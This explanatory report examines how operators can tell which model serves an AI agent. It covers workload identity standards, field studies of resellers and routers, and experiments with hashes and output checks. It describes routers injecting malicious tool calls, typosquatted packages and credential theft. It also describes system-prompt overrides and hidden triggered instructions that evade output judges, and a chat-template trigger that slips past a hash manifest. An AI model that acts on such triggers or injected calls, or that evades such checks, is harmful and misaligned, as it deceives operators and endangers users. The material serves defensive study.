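The refund agent needs rules about which of these general mechanisms to use and what to record. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth (a standard for granting limited access) for this purpose. By September 2026 the working group had adopted it under the new name draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The details below come from the July 2026 version.

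The draft's main diagram shows the model as separate from the agent workload, which fits deployments B and C well. In deployment A, the two share a container and a single SPIFFE ID, and the agent must have exactly one identifier.

Authentication between agent and model mostly runs in one direction. The draft treats the model as a protected resource, like any tool, and describes how an agent proves its identity to it. Providers have begun to support this. The minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) link to guides from OpenAI and Anthropic on workload identity federation, in which a workload exchanges the credential from its own platform for one that the provider accepts. With federation, the runtime in deployment C would no longer need a stored API key, and Acme would have better evidence of who was calling. Federation would not give the shop any more evidence of which model answered.

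The draft deliberately leaves open what an operator should check before issuing a credential, a step it calls posture assessment. Possible signals include software measurements, build provenance, reports from trusted execution environments, configuration and plain assertions by the operator. One signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, and the draft requires no particular mechanism or format. An operator could follow it by measuring the model's weights or by checking only the namespace. Operators are, however, expected to repeat the assessment at each renewal. SPIRE appears to reuse one inspection for many X.509 certificates, which would not meet that expectation.

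Every deployment must keep tamper-evident audit records with at least seven kinds of information. For the refund, they might look like this:

| Required information | Value for the refund |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refunds` |
| User or system on whose behalf the agent acts, if any | Customer 5521 |
| Resource or tool | Refund tool |
| Action and authorisation decision | Refund €40 on order 8812, allowed |
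| Time and a correlation ID | 14:03:07, request `7f3c` |
| Posture or risk state that influenced the decision | Namespace, service account and image digest matched |
| Remediation or revocation, with its cause | None |

The record has no field that identifies the model, and it would be identical in deployments A, B and C. The omission is a little surprising, because the same part of the draft lists language models among the parties that need stable, verifiable identifiers for a full audit. It also advises operators to correlate events across agents, tools and models.

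An operator could still get a model's name into the records. The posture field could include the name if the platform had checked it. The runtime's call to the model might also produce a separate audit record with the model as the resource, and a shared correlation ID could then link that record to the refund. In deployment B the shop controls both logs and could do this today. In deployment C the record would name the Acme endpoint or alias that the runtime requested, which does not necessarily identify the model that handled the call.

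According to notes from the IETF's July 2026 meeting, one participant objected that the draft conflates definitions, and another said that not every agent is a workload. Yaron Sheffer, co-author of the HTTP signatures draft, supported the work but warned in a June review, reproduced in a mailing-list reply by Bu (2026), that a company renting an agent from a vendor may be unable to attest it or control its identity. He thought the approach was therefore much better suited to software a company builds itself. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the framework for platforms that host many agents for each customer. It gives each agent an opaque identifier, so a tool server cannot read a model name from it.

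Sheffer also suggested attaching fresh attestation to individual messages, inside a proof token or an HTTP signature. That would help with changes made after the SVID was issued, if the attestation covered the changed component.

### Red Hat's Kagenti demonstration

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes SPIFFE in a working agent system. The demonstration runs on OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, and uses Kagenti, an open-source project that discovers and manages agents. Red Hat presents it as technology under development, not a supported product.

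In the example, a user called Alice asks an agent called `summarizer-tech` to read a document. The request reaches the document service with two kinds of identity:

1. The connection uses mutual TLS, with a one-hour certificate for `spiffe://demo.example.com/service/agent-service`. The agent service is a gateway through which users reach several agents.
2. The request contains a token that names `summarizer-tech` as the agent and Alice as the person it acts for. A proxy beside the agent service obtains this token from the login server in exchange for Alice's own, so the agent service needs no authentication code.

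The document service then queries a policy engine to check whether this user and this agent may both see the document. The agent can never have more access than Alice. Red Hat says it doesn't also give Alice a SPIFFE ID because SPIRE suits long-lived services, while users come and go with each login.

In this design the SVID identifies neither the agent nor the model. Kagenti can give agents their own SPIFFE IDs where the deployment allows it, but the image digest would be a poor way to tell them apart. Red Hat deploys the same generic summariser image several times, under names such as `summarizer-hr` and `summarizer-tech`, and all the copies have the same digest. An administrator would need labels such as service accounts to distinguish them.

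The names carry no permissions by themselves. The policy lets `summarizer-hr` access HR documents and `summarizer-tech` access finance and engineering ones, and a newly deployed `summarizer-everything` could access nothing until somebody added a rule for it. This is a sensible way to limit damage and works whichever model is running, but for the same reason it provides no evidence about the model. If an operator replaced the model behind `summarizer-tech`, the certificate, the token and the policy decision would stay the same.

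### Model output and ordinary code

Suppose a developer at the shop adds a rule to the runtime that refunds €40 if a parcel is more than 14 days late. The rule is ordinary code and never calls a model. The new image passes review, the pipeline registers its digest, and the runtime receives its usual SVID. When a parcel passes that limit, the runtime opens a mutual TLS connection and signs an HTTP message that covers the order number and the amount. Every check at the tool server passes, as it would if a model had read the customer's complaint and proposed the refund.

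Mutual TLS, proof tokens and HTTP signatures all tie the request to a key that the runtime holds, but none of them shows that the request came from a model's output. This matters even when the runtime is honest, because runtimes mix model calls with fixed rules, spending caps and retries. For example, a model might propose the refund at 13:58 and the first attempt time out. Acme moves its alias at 14:00, and the runtime's retry succeeds at 14:03. An investigator who looked up which snapshot the alias pointed to at 14:03 would blame the wrong model.

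This gap exists partly because credentials are kept away from the model, so it has no key to sign what it proposes. Bu suggests going further and putting all keys behind a separate component that can reject requests from the model and runtime. This would limit what an attacker could do through prompt injection, but the component would still have to rely on the runtime to identify which requests a model had proposed.

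The inference server is better placed to supply the evidence because it can hold a key and computes the model's text. In deployment B, the runtime could keep the signed response that proposed the refund and pass it to the tool server with the request. The tool server could then check that `spiffe://shop.example/inference/main` had produced a proposal for €40 on order 8812. The check would not show which weights the inference server had read from the volume. For that reason, some proposals, including one in the document list of the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, would put attestation evidence into the identity token itself.

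## Field studies: what hosted model services and routers deliver

An agent that calls an outside provider, like the refund agent in deployment C, receives text from machines the agent's owner cannot inspect. Several research groups have bought access to such services and compared the replies with those from the model's maker. They found many mismatches, but identifying the causes was much harder.

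The caller's SVID would have stayed the same in almost every case below. SPIRE issues it after checking the agent runtime on its own machine, and nothing a reseller, router or provider does afterwards affects that check. The few exceptions involve changes to the runtime or to an inference server that the agent's owner runs.

### Resellers of well-known models

OpenAI and Google do not sell their models everywhere, and some researchers find the official prices too high, so a resale market has developed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". A shadow API accepts requests under an official model name, pays for upstream access with its own credentials, and does not document where it sends the requests. The definition excludes services such as OpenRouter that disclose their routing.

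To find these services, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of the projects called a language model over an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, collected new ones from the code they found, and repeated the search until no more turned up. They found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services have since closed. The search covers academic use well but provides little evidence about what companies buy.

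Zhang and colleagues audited three of the services, labelled A, E and H, in depth. They chose these three for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models on each service, or 24 endpoints in total, and ran every test three times against the official API as well.

On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, service E averaged 2.64 percentage points below the official APIs, while service A averaged 9.81 points below. The largest gap was on medical licensing questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The resellers' version also complied less with one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training), scoring about 0.67 for harmfulness against 0.90 through the official API, so a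 safety researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk from the real model.

The team then ran a fingerprint test, which compares answers to probing questions with those of known models and had error rates of 3% to 5% in a controlled trial. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised:

| Model sold | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
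| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | A dated DeepSeek-V3 snapshot |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of these look like cheating, such as a small open model sold as GPT-4o-mini. But in four of the eleven, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, so saving money seems an unlikely motive. The DeepSeek-V3 match could be an older release served under the same name.

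The GPT-5 result is the hardest to believe. Endpoints whose fingerprints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on the mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.33% on that competition in a separate test by the researchers. They suggest that a substitute can keep up with the advertised model on standard tasks, but it seems more likely that the fingerprinting misidentified the model or that the services sent the two tests to different models.

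Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, had the correct fingerprint at all three resellers, although its medical accuracy had fallen sharply. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. The three services agreed with the official answers on almost the same share of questions (49.57% to 49.65%), so they may have shared a supplier or a default setting. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed this failure, the largest in the audit.

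Two other kinds of evidence support the finding of inconsistency. In 40 of 66 comparisons, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that two sets of replies came from the same distribution. In 35% of the endpoint-benchmark pairs, response times varied more than twice as much as on the official API. Switching between models could cause this variation, but so could retries on an overloaded connection.

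The researchers use "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint, and they say the term does not establish the operator's intent. They could not confirm which model was behind any endpoint, determine whether an endpoint changed models over time, or extend the results to the other 14 services. The 45.83% is therefore a failure rate for 24 endpoints at three popular resellers, and a poor estimate of how common substitution is elsewhere.

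Switching an agent to a shadow API usually takes one edit to the web address in the runtime's settings. As with a change of model name, SPIRE would detect the edit only if the setting were in a file inside a pinned image, and it would not detect anything the reseller did later.

### Twenty routers, tested twice

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, ran a similar study on newer models. They tested 20 API routers ("relays") that sold OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more.

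For each model, the team chose 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models got wrong. They asked each question five times, through the router and through the official API, and flagged a router if its accuracy differed significantly from the official API's. The test flagged seven of the ten cheap routers and two of the other ten.

The link with price looks strong, but the p-value is 0.07, the sample was not random, and the team had enlarged it after a pilot of cheap services. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints. A low price is perhaps a reason to test a router more carefully, but routers at normal prices still need testing.

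Wu and colleagues repeated the measurements 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of router and model. Nine pairs failed both times, five failed only the first time and two failed only the second. Some of these changes were small enough to be noise, and they did not measure how often the official API would fail the same test when compared with itself over the same interval.

One router that charged the official price for Astra matched the official accuracy in the first round but fell about 25 points short in the second. Some of its replies said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other replies to the same question were correct. This pattern fits a router that sends some of its traffic to an older model, the kind of substitution a customer is least likely to notice from a few test questions.

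The test also misses many substitutions. The team simulated routers that replaced some of Astra's replies with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. The test flagged only 4% of the simulated routers when a quarter of the replies were replaced, and 77.7% when half were. It flagged every simulated router that replaced a quarter of the replies with Claude Haiku 4.5, which is less similar to Astra. A router that passes could therefore still be using a similar model to answer a substantial share of requests.

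A router that fails a test may be serving the right model with extra instructions. For one short question, the official API counted 36 input tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), while three routers reported about 4,400. Most of the excess was cached text of a fixed size, which a hidden system prompt would produce, though false accounting could too. Another router reported about 59,500 extra tokens per request for Opus, and its replies read like a coding assistant's. In an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusals, so added text can probably lower a score sharply even if the weights are unchanged.

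The customer pays for the extra tokens, whether or not the reported text exists. At one of the routers with a large excess, the team could compare the account balance before and after the test, and the charges included the extra tokens.

Routers also return a model name with each reply, but this is weak evidence of which model answered because the router controls that name. One router returned the name of a dated Astra snapshot for 101 of 185 replies and the undated name for the rest. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the router had used two routes or had labelled the same route in two ways.

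### Routers that alter the tool call

A router can also forward a request to the right model and then change the reply. For an agent, this may be worse than getting a reply from a weaker model, because the runtime acts on what it receives. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that an agent cannot tell from outside whether a router has returned the provider's exact response, and proposes sealing the router in a trusted execution environment.

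In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) checked whether routers altered replies. They bought access to 28 paid routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls.

According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), the researchers ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for network connections, file changes and unusual processes. They counted an injection only if the router had rewritten a call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled. In one example of the technique, a router changes the package name `requests` to `reqeusts`, and the agent installs the attacker's package from the usual registry.

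Two of the nine routers used triggers that concealed their attacks. One made no attack during the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go project in a mode that runs commands without asking the user. Such triggers are much stronger evidence of intent than any accuracy gap, because nobody writes one by accident. They still do not identify who is responsible, because routers often buy access from other routers, and a customer who configures the first one cannot see the rest of the chain.

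The study also measured theft. With 17 free routers, someone used the AWS credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one router drained a planted cryptocurrency wallet. This theft doesn't require changing the model or its reply, so even a perfect record of which model answered would not have revealed it.

Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The true rate among these routers could also be higher, since the researchers may not have set off every trigger.

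Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injection in 3,332 replies from their 20 routers. The two results are compatible, because if 2% of routers were malicious, a sample of 20 would contain 0.4 malicious routers on average and most likely none. The researchers also sent short requests without credentials and never executed a returned command, so they might not have triggered an attack.

Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had explicitly disabled them. One router returned 24 of the 30 calls. The official APIs never did this, and neither did any router in the second round. The calls named a tool that did nothing, and the researchers could not tell whether a router had added them or a model had produced them despite the setting. An agent runtime should reject such calls in either case.

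What happens when an altered call does reach an agent? Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested this in a controlled experiment. They built a router that injected malicious actions in four ways:

- It replaced the provider's reply with a malicious tool call.
- It left the reply intact and appended a malicious call.
- It inserted the call and rewrote the explanation to match.
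- It regenerated the whole reply with a model, so that the malicious call read as a natural part of it.

One study tested four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, with 400 injection samples. Without added protection, the agents' defence success rate was 0% for every type of injection. Lists of permitted commands and a review by a second model helped, but neither fully prevented the attack.

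Fu and colleagues recorded the provider's reply, the version the router delivered and the action the agent took, so they could identify exactly where a malicious action had entered. An investigator of a real incident usually has only the router's version and the agent's action. The researchers supplied the hostile router themselves, so the experiment shows how much harm such a router can do, but not how many routers are hostile.

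In all these attacks, as with the altered refund, the runtime keeps its SVID and uses it to authenticate the attacker's command. Signed tool calls would let the runtime detect the change, but Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs them.

### Faults and rerouting at the model providers

Buying directly from the model's maker removes the router, but the service can still behave unexpectedly. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault from 5 August to 4 September and reports that it affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

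Anthropic later published a postmortem, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises. A routing error related to the length of the context window affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted some output from three models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

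InfoQ describes faults in routing, configuration and compilation, not a swap of weights, but a customer would still have received a different service from the one they had tested. The 16% figure is unusually good evidence of frequency because Anthropic could count its own requests, whereas outside researchers have to estimate from samples. But customers have to take Anthropic's word for both the figure and the cause.

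Neither the routing error nor the compiler bug would have changed any customer's SVID. Inside Anthropic, a separate SPIFFE ID for each group of servers could in principle have exposed the routing error, if the component that forwarded requests had required the correct ID. It would not have exposed the compiler bug, because a server with the correct ID can still compute the wrong answer.

The complaints in spring 2026 had a different source. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in its agent products:

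- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep replies short, which lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation.

Anthropic said its API and inference systems were unaffected. The model seemed weaker to users, but the company had changed the runtime around it.

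If a company had packaged Claude Code in a container image and pinned its digest, a new release would have failed SPIFFE attestation until somebody registered the new digest, even if the model was the same. The check would have passed throughout the faults of August 2025, because it detects changes to the runtime, not faults on the provider's servers.

OpenAI has deliberately rerouted some requests. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving sensitive or emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reports that the company confirmed the rerouting.

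The record is clearer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When automated monitors detected suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI sent the request to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, OpenAI did not notify users of the switch in every version of Codex. A thread on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a company statement that it planned to add notifications to all versions.

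The notice arrived in February 2026, in a code change described in *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026). OpenAI's server sends the model's name with each response, and Codex compares it with the name of the model it requested. If they differ, Codex shows one warning for that turn. The comparison also covers a change partway through a response. By April, a flagged user's entire request went to GPT-5.2 and the user saw a notice, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

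The reported model name is the most useful evidence about individual requests in any of these cases, and collecting it takes almost no effort. An operator could log the name with the tool call that followed, which would fill the gap in the refund agent's audit record. This would catch rerouting that the provider discloses, but not a provider that misreports the name or a router that rewrites it on the way back.

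Providers can also misreport such names by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic investigated a fault that counted some users' Sonnet usage as usage of Opus, a more expensive model. Anthropic's *Model usage attribution issues* (2025) gives no sign that the wrong model had answered. An investigator who relied on the usage record would have concluded that one model had been substituted for the other, which probably did not happen.

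According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a suspicious API request may now return an error, and OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model. For some API and Codex requests, OpenAI has also let users choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. An error or an explicit choice is much better for an agent's operator than a silent switch of models, because the runtime can detect the change.

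Aliases remain a problem because, as OpenAI warns on the same page, the model behind an alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Two companies could therefore send the same model name on the same day and get different models without any fault or deception.

### The same Kimi weights at different vendors

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison, because anyone can download and run the weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and competes with other vendors to sell access to them. In 2025 it began testing how well those vendors' versions called tools.

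Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* replays a fixed set of prompts at each vendor and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot's verifier measures whether the vendor's version calls a tool in the same situations as the official one and whether its calls follow the required format. The format matters because a tool server will usually reject a call with a missing or misnamed field.

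Moonshot found significant differences between vendors. It used its own API as the baseline, so that API cannot score badly on the first measure, and Moonshot benefits if customers distrust its competitors. The second measure is harder to bias because it only checks whether a call fits the format.

*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, supports the basic finding. It gives Moonshot's result for Kimi K2 as 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, with no format errors. The engineer then ran a published copy of the K2 weights on vLLM with its default setup and called the result "broken". The engineer had chosen the weights and knew their exact version, so the problem was not that someone had substituted a cheaper model.

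Moonshot AI traced many of the poor benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later Kimi K2.6, the company says it responded by enforcing the correct settings on its own API. It also built a broader set of six tests, covering image inputs, long answers and coding as well as tool calls, and released all but the coding test. Moonshot's full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A customer could therefore run the released tests before choosing a vendor, but running them before each refund would be impractical.

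These tests measure a vendor's overall reliability, and a low score could come from bad settings, faulty software, weights at reduced precision or a different model. The harm to an agent's owner is much the same whatever the cause, because the refund fails or goes to the wrong order. An investigator has to tell the causes apart, and a hash of the weights would confirm or rule out only some of them. In the vLLM case, the hash would have been correct even though the tool calls failed.

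The caller's SVID would be the same at every vendor. If the shop ran Kimi itself, as in deployment B, a pinned image digest would at least detect a new version of vLLM on the inference server. SPIFFE could then catch a change that a hash of the weights would miss, provided the shop had tested that software version before registering it.

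## Controlled experiments on component hashes and output checks

The field researchers compared replies from machines they could not inspect, so they rarely knew what had changed, or whether anything had. An experimenter who builds the agent can change only one part and see which checks detect the change.

### Six components, changed one at a time

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, built a benchmark called DIB-Bench to do this. They treat an agent as a stack of six components and list each one, with its hash, in a manifest. One manifest describes the agent that somebody tested and approved, and another describes the agent now running. If any pair of hashes differs, the running agent fails the comparison. Each kind of tampering changes exactly one component:

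| Component | Tampering |
|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer (which splits text into word fragments) | Another model answers |
| System prompt | The prompt gains an unauthorised override |
| Tool specifications and router | A restricted tool appears safe |
| Retrieval policy and documents | The documents or policy contain an override |
| Runtime dependencies | The description of the runtime changes |
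| Postprocessor | Code alters the text after the model has generated it |

The team gave the clean agent and each of the six tampered ones 120 synthetic tasks, such as applying a policy, choosing a tool and refusing to reveal a secret. They repeated this for each combination of three pairs of small open-weight models and three random seeds, which gives 7,560 scored examples. In the model substitution condition, Qwen2.5-7B replaced Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B.

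### How often each evaluator accepted a tampered agent

Two sets of fixed rules and two language models scored the outputs. The table gives the percentage each of them accepted.

| Agent | Standard rules | Strict rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model substitution | 95.2 | 72.4 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| Prompt tampering | 95.3 | 81.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
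| Tool tampering | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval tampering | 89.0 | 67.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Dependency tampering | 97.4 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Postprocessor tampering | 61.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Mean of the six tampered agents | 88.6 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

The hash comparison accepted the clean agent every time and never accepted a tampered one. GPT-5-nano, the strongest judge in the study, accepted 99.7% of outputs from the clean agent and 98.6% after a model substitution.

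Su and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering. Mean acceptance of tampered outputs does rise, from 88.6% for the standard rules to 89.3% for Qwen3-8B and 94.1% for GPT-5-nano, but the two models also accept more clean outputs than the rules do. Detection depends on the gap between the acceptance rates for clean and tampered outputs, which is 9.0 points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. By that measure, Qwen3-8B does better than the rules and GPT-5-nano does worse. GPT-5-nano is also a small model from 2025, and the team ran it at minimal reasoning effort, so we can infer little from the result about the best judges of late 2026.

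The explanation behind the claim is more convincing than the trend. The judges scored each answer's quality, and most of the tampered agents gave good answers. Asking GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a deviating system, instead of scoring quality, did not help. It flagged 54.0% of the clean outputs and 52.6% of the prompt-tampered ones.

Output checks revealed some substitutions more clearly than others, depending on the models. When the 1.5B model replaced the 7B one, only 38.3% of outputs passed the strict rules. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B, the pass rate under the standard rules rose from 92.8% to 100%, so an operator who watched only the score would have seen an improvement. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, the 1.5B model completed 4 of 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the declared model.

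Output checks also did well on tasks that happened to use the changed component. For example, the agent with the tampered postprocessor passed 0% of the secret-keeping tasks under the standard rules. A stricter threshold can't replace such tasks, because requiring 90% of outputs to pass the strict rules rejects the clean agent as well as all six tampered ones.

### The limit on output tests

Su and colleagues also prove a bound on what any output test can achieve. Call the clean agent A and the tampered one B. For a prompt x, the total variation distance TV(A(x), B(x)) is the largest difference between the probabilities the two agents give to any set of replies. It is 0 if their replies follow the same distribution and 1 if they never produce the same reply. The average over prompts drawn from the test distribution D is the output shift:

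ε = E<sub>x∼D</sub>[TV(A(x), B(x))]

A test T examines N independent prompts with their replies and guesses whether the agent is tampered. Its advantage is how much more often it reports tampering for B than for A, and the theorem limits this to:

|Pr[T reports tampering | B] − Pr[T reports tampering | A]| ≤ Nε

The paper derives this from a general property of total variation, but a simpler argument gives the same bound. One can pair the two agents' random choices so that their replies to a random prompt differ with probability ε. Over N prompts, the chance that any reply differs is then at most Nε. If none differs, the test receives the same data in both cases and must give the same answer.

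Suppose ε = 0.001 and an auditor sends N = 100 prompts. The advantage is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so a test that wrongly flags the clean agent 5% of the time can flag the tampered one at most 15% of the time. If ε = 0, the advantage is zero however many prompts the auditor sends.

If ε is above zero, the proof shows that (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) samples are enough for an error rate of at most δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7.4 million samples. The test in the proof also requires knowing which replies to count, which in practice means knowing roughly what the tampered agent does.

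The theorem has limited bearing on ordinary model swaps, because different weights usually produce different text. Qwen2.5-7B and its 1.5B replacement gave identical replies to only 37.5% of the probes chosen to tell models apart. The study used no random sampling, so ε on those probes is the share of replies that differ, or 62.5%. A few such probes could in principle separate these two known models, which is why researchers try behavioural fingerprints. The judges missed most substitutions because they reduced each reply to a pass or a fail, which discards most of the difference in the text.

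A change that takes effect only on a trigger is a better example of ε near zero. Su and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt that applied only if the input contained a certain token. On the ordinary tasks, the tampered Qwen2.5-7B agent always made the same decision as the clean one. On 58 prompts with the trigger, 81.0% of its outputs were harmful. The figure was 48.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because a more capable model follows a hidden instruction more reliably.

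The researchers treat the perfect match on ordinary tasks as ε = 0. The data don't fully support this, since two agents can word the same decision differently and a finite set of tasks can miss a rare difference. But a normal evaluation would certainly have passed the agent, while the hash comparison failed it because the prompt had changed.

### An honest observer and a complete list

The hash comparison's perfect record is only a minor experimental finding. The researchers changed a component, their own software hashed the changed version, and SHA-256 produced a different value, as it always does in practice. The comparison works only if an honest observer examines the components that are actually running, since a dishonest operator could report the approved hash. Su and colleagues leave forged manifests out of the study and suggest signed build records or hardware attestation as stronger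 sources for the hashes.

DIB-Bench hashes a structured text record of each component. For the model, the record that Su and colleagues recommend contains a revision ID and hashes of the tokenizer and the chat template (which formats messages for the model). So the check seems to have covered a description of the model but not its weight files. It would catch a server that openly loads another revision, but probably not one whose weights somebody had overwritten under the same ID.

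The team ran two tests of the hash comparison, with 120 examples for each change. In one, they changed things the manifest did not declare. Every hash still matched, even though raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33.3% of the outputs and adding an instruction to the chat template changed 77.5%.

The test of harmless changes had two cases. In one, the system prompt was reworded without altering its meaning, and in the other, a software dependency was updated to a new patch version. The modified agents made all the same decisions as the clean agent, but every hash comparison failed.

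A hash comparison therefore detects changes in what the manifest covers, but it cannot determine whether a change matters, so someone has to review each mismatch. The manifest makes this easier by showing which component to check. In the main study, every mismatch pointed to exactly the part the researchers had changed.

A hash comparison can miss an attack that uses a component the manifest omits. When Su and colleagues moved their trigger from the system prompt to the chat template, which the manifest did not then cover, the agent passed both the output tests and the hash comparison. With the trigger present, 86.2% of its outputs were harmful. Adding the template to the manifest closes this gap, but an attacker could still use another unlisted component.

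A SPIRE registration entry that pins an image digest works like a manifest with a single hash for the whole image, so a mismatch does not show which part changed.

### What a manifest can list

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposed extending the idea to agents, with entries for model weights, system prompts, initial memories and tool servers. When the survey appeared in April, the proposal had no ratified standard or prototype.

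*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) provided a working schema two months later. The schema identifies the model by provider, name, version and hosting mode. It also records hashes of prompts, the tools and their permissions, memory, approval rules, credentials and logging. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their comparison program identified the type of every change.

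That result is useful for reviewing a planned release, but the experiment changed only the manifests and compared them without a running agent. The schema also lets a developer mark a field as unknown, which is sensible because few companies would publish their prompts. For an agent that calls an outside provider, the model entry would probably contain little more than the provider's name for the model.

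Tools on other people's servers have the same problem. A hash of a tool's definition covers its name, description and input format, but not the code that runs when an agent calls it. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven gave responses that differed from those recorded, although their version numbers had not changed. These differences aren't necessarily malicious, but a hash of the definition would not have revealed them.

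Their remedy is to record a trusted tool's responses to a bank of test inputs, and later send a secret random selection of those inputs again. The number of probes needed to pick the right tool depends on how differently the impostors behave. If n + k tools are candidates and every wrong one differs from the right one by at least γ on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate stays below δ when the number of probes m satisfies:

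m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

With ten candidates and a 5% error limit, this comes to 48 probes for γ = 0.5 and about 1,200 for γ = 0.1. As with DIB-Bench, this calculation does not help when the probes miss the difference. In the researchers' tests, two tools had changed in ways that no stored probe reached, and both passed every time.

### Names, hashes and signed reports

The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing whether a workload identity reveals a model swap. It had eight organisations whose agents sent each other requests, and every agent had a key and a certificate, much like those SPIFFE gives workloads. One attack silently replaced the model behind a university registrar's agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

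Checking signatures and certificates stopped none of these attacks, because the agent's key and certificate had not changed. The replacement model did its job normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the change either. Adding a check of the agent's configuration stopped every model replacement. It also raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% for replaced system prompts and from 81% to 100% for poisoned tools.

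The configuration check compares the system prompt's SHA-256 hash with an approved value. It identifies a tool by its module and function name, so a function that an attacker edited without changing either name would presumably pass. It also compares the running model with the approved one. The agents in the simulation used hosted models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights the researchers did not have, so the check must compare model names or settings. The timing is consistent with this, since the check took 0.2 microseconds without the prompt hash, far too short to read a file of weights.

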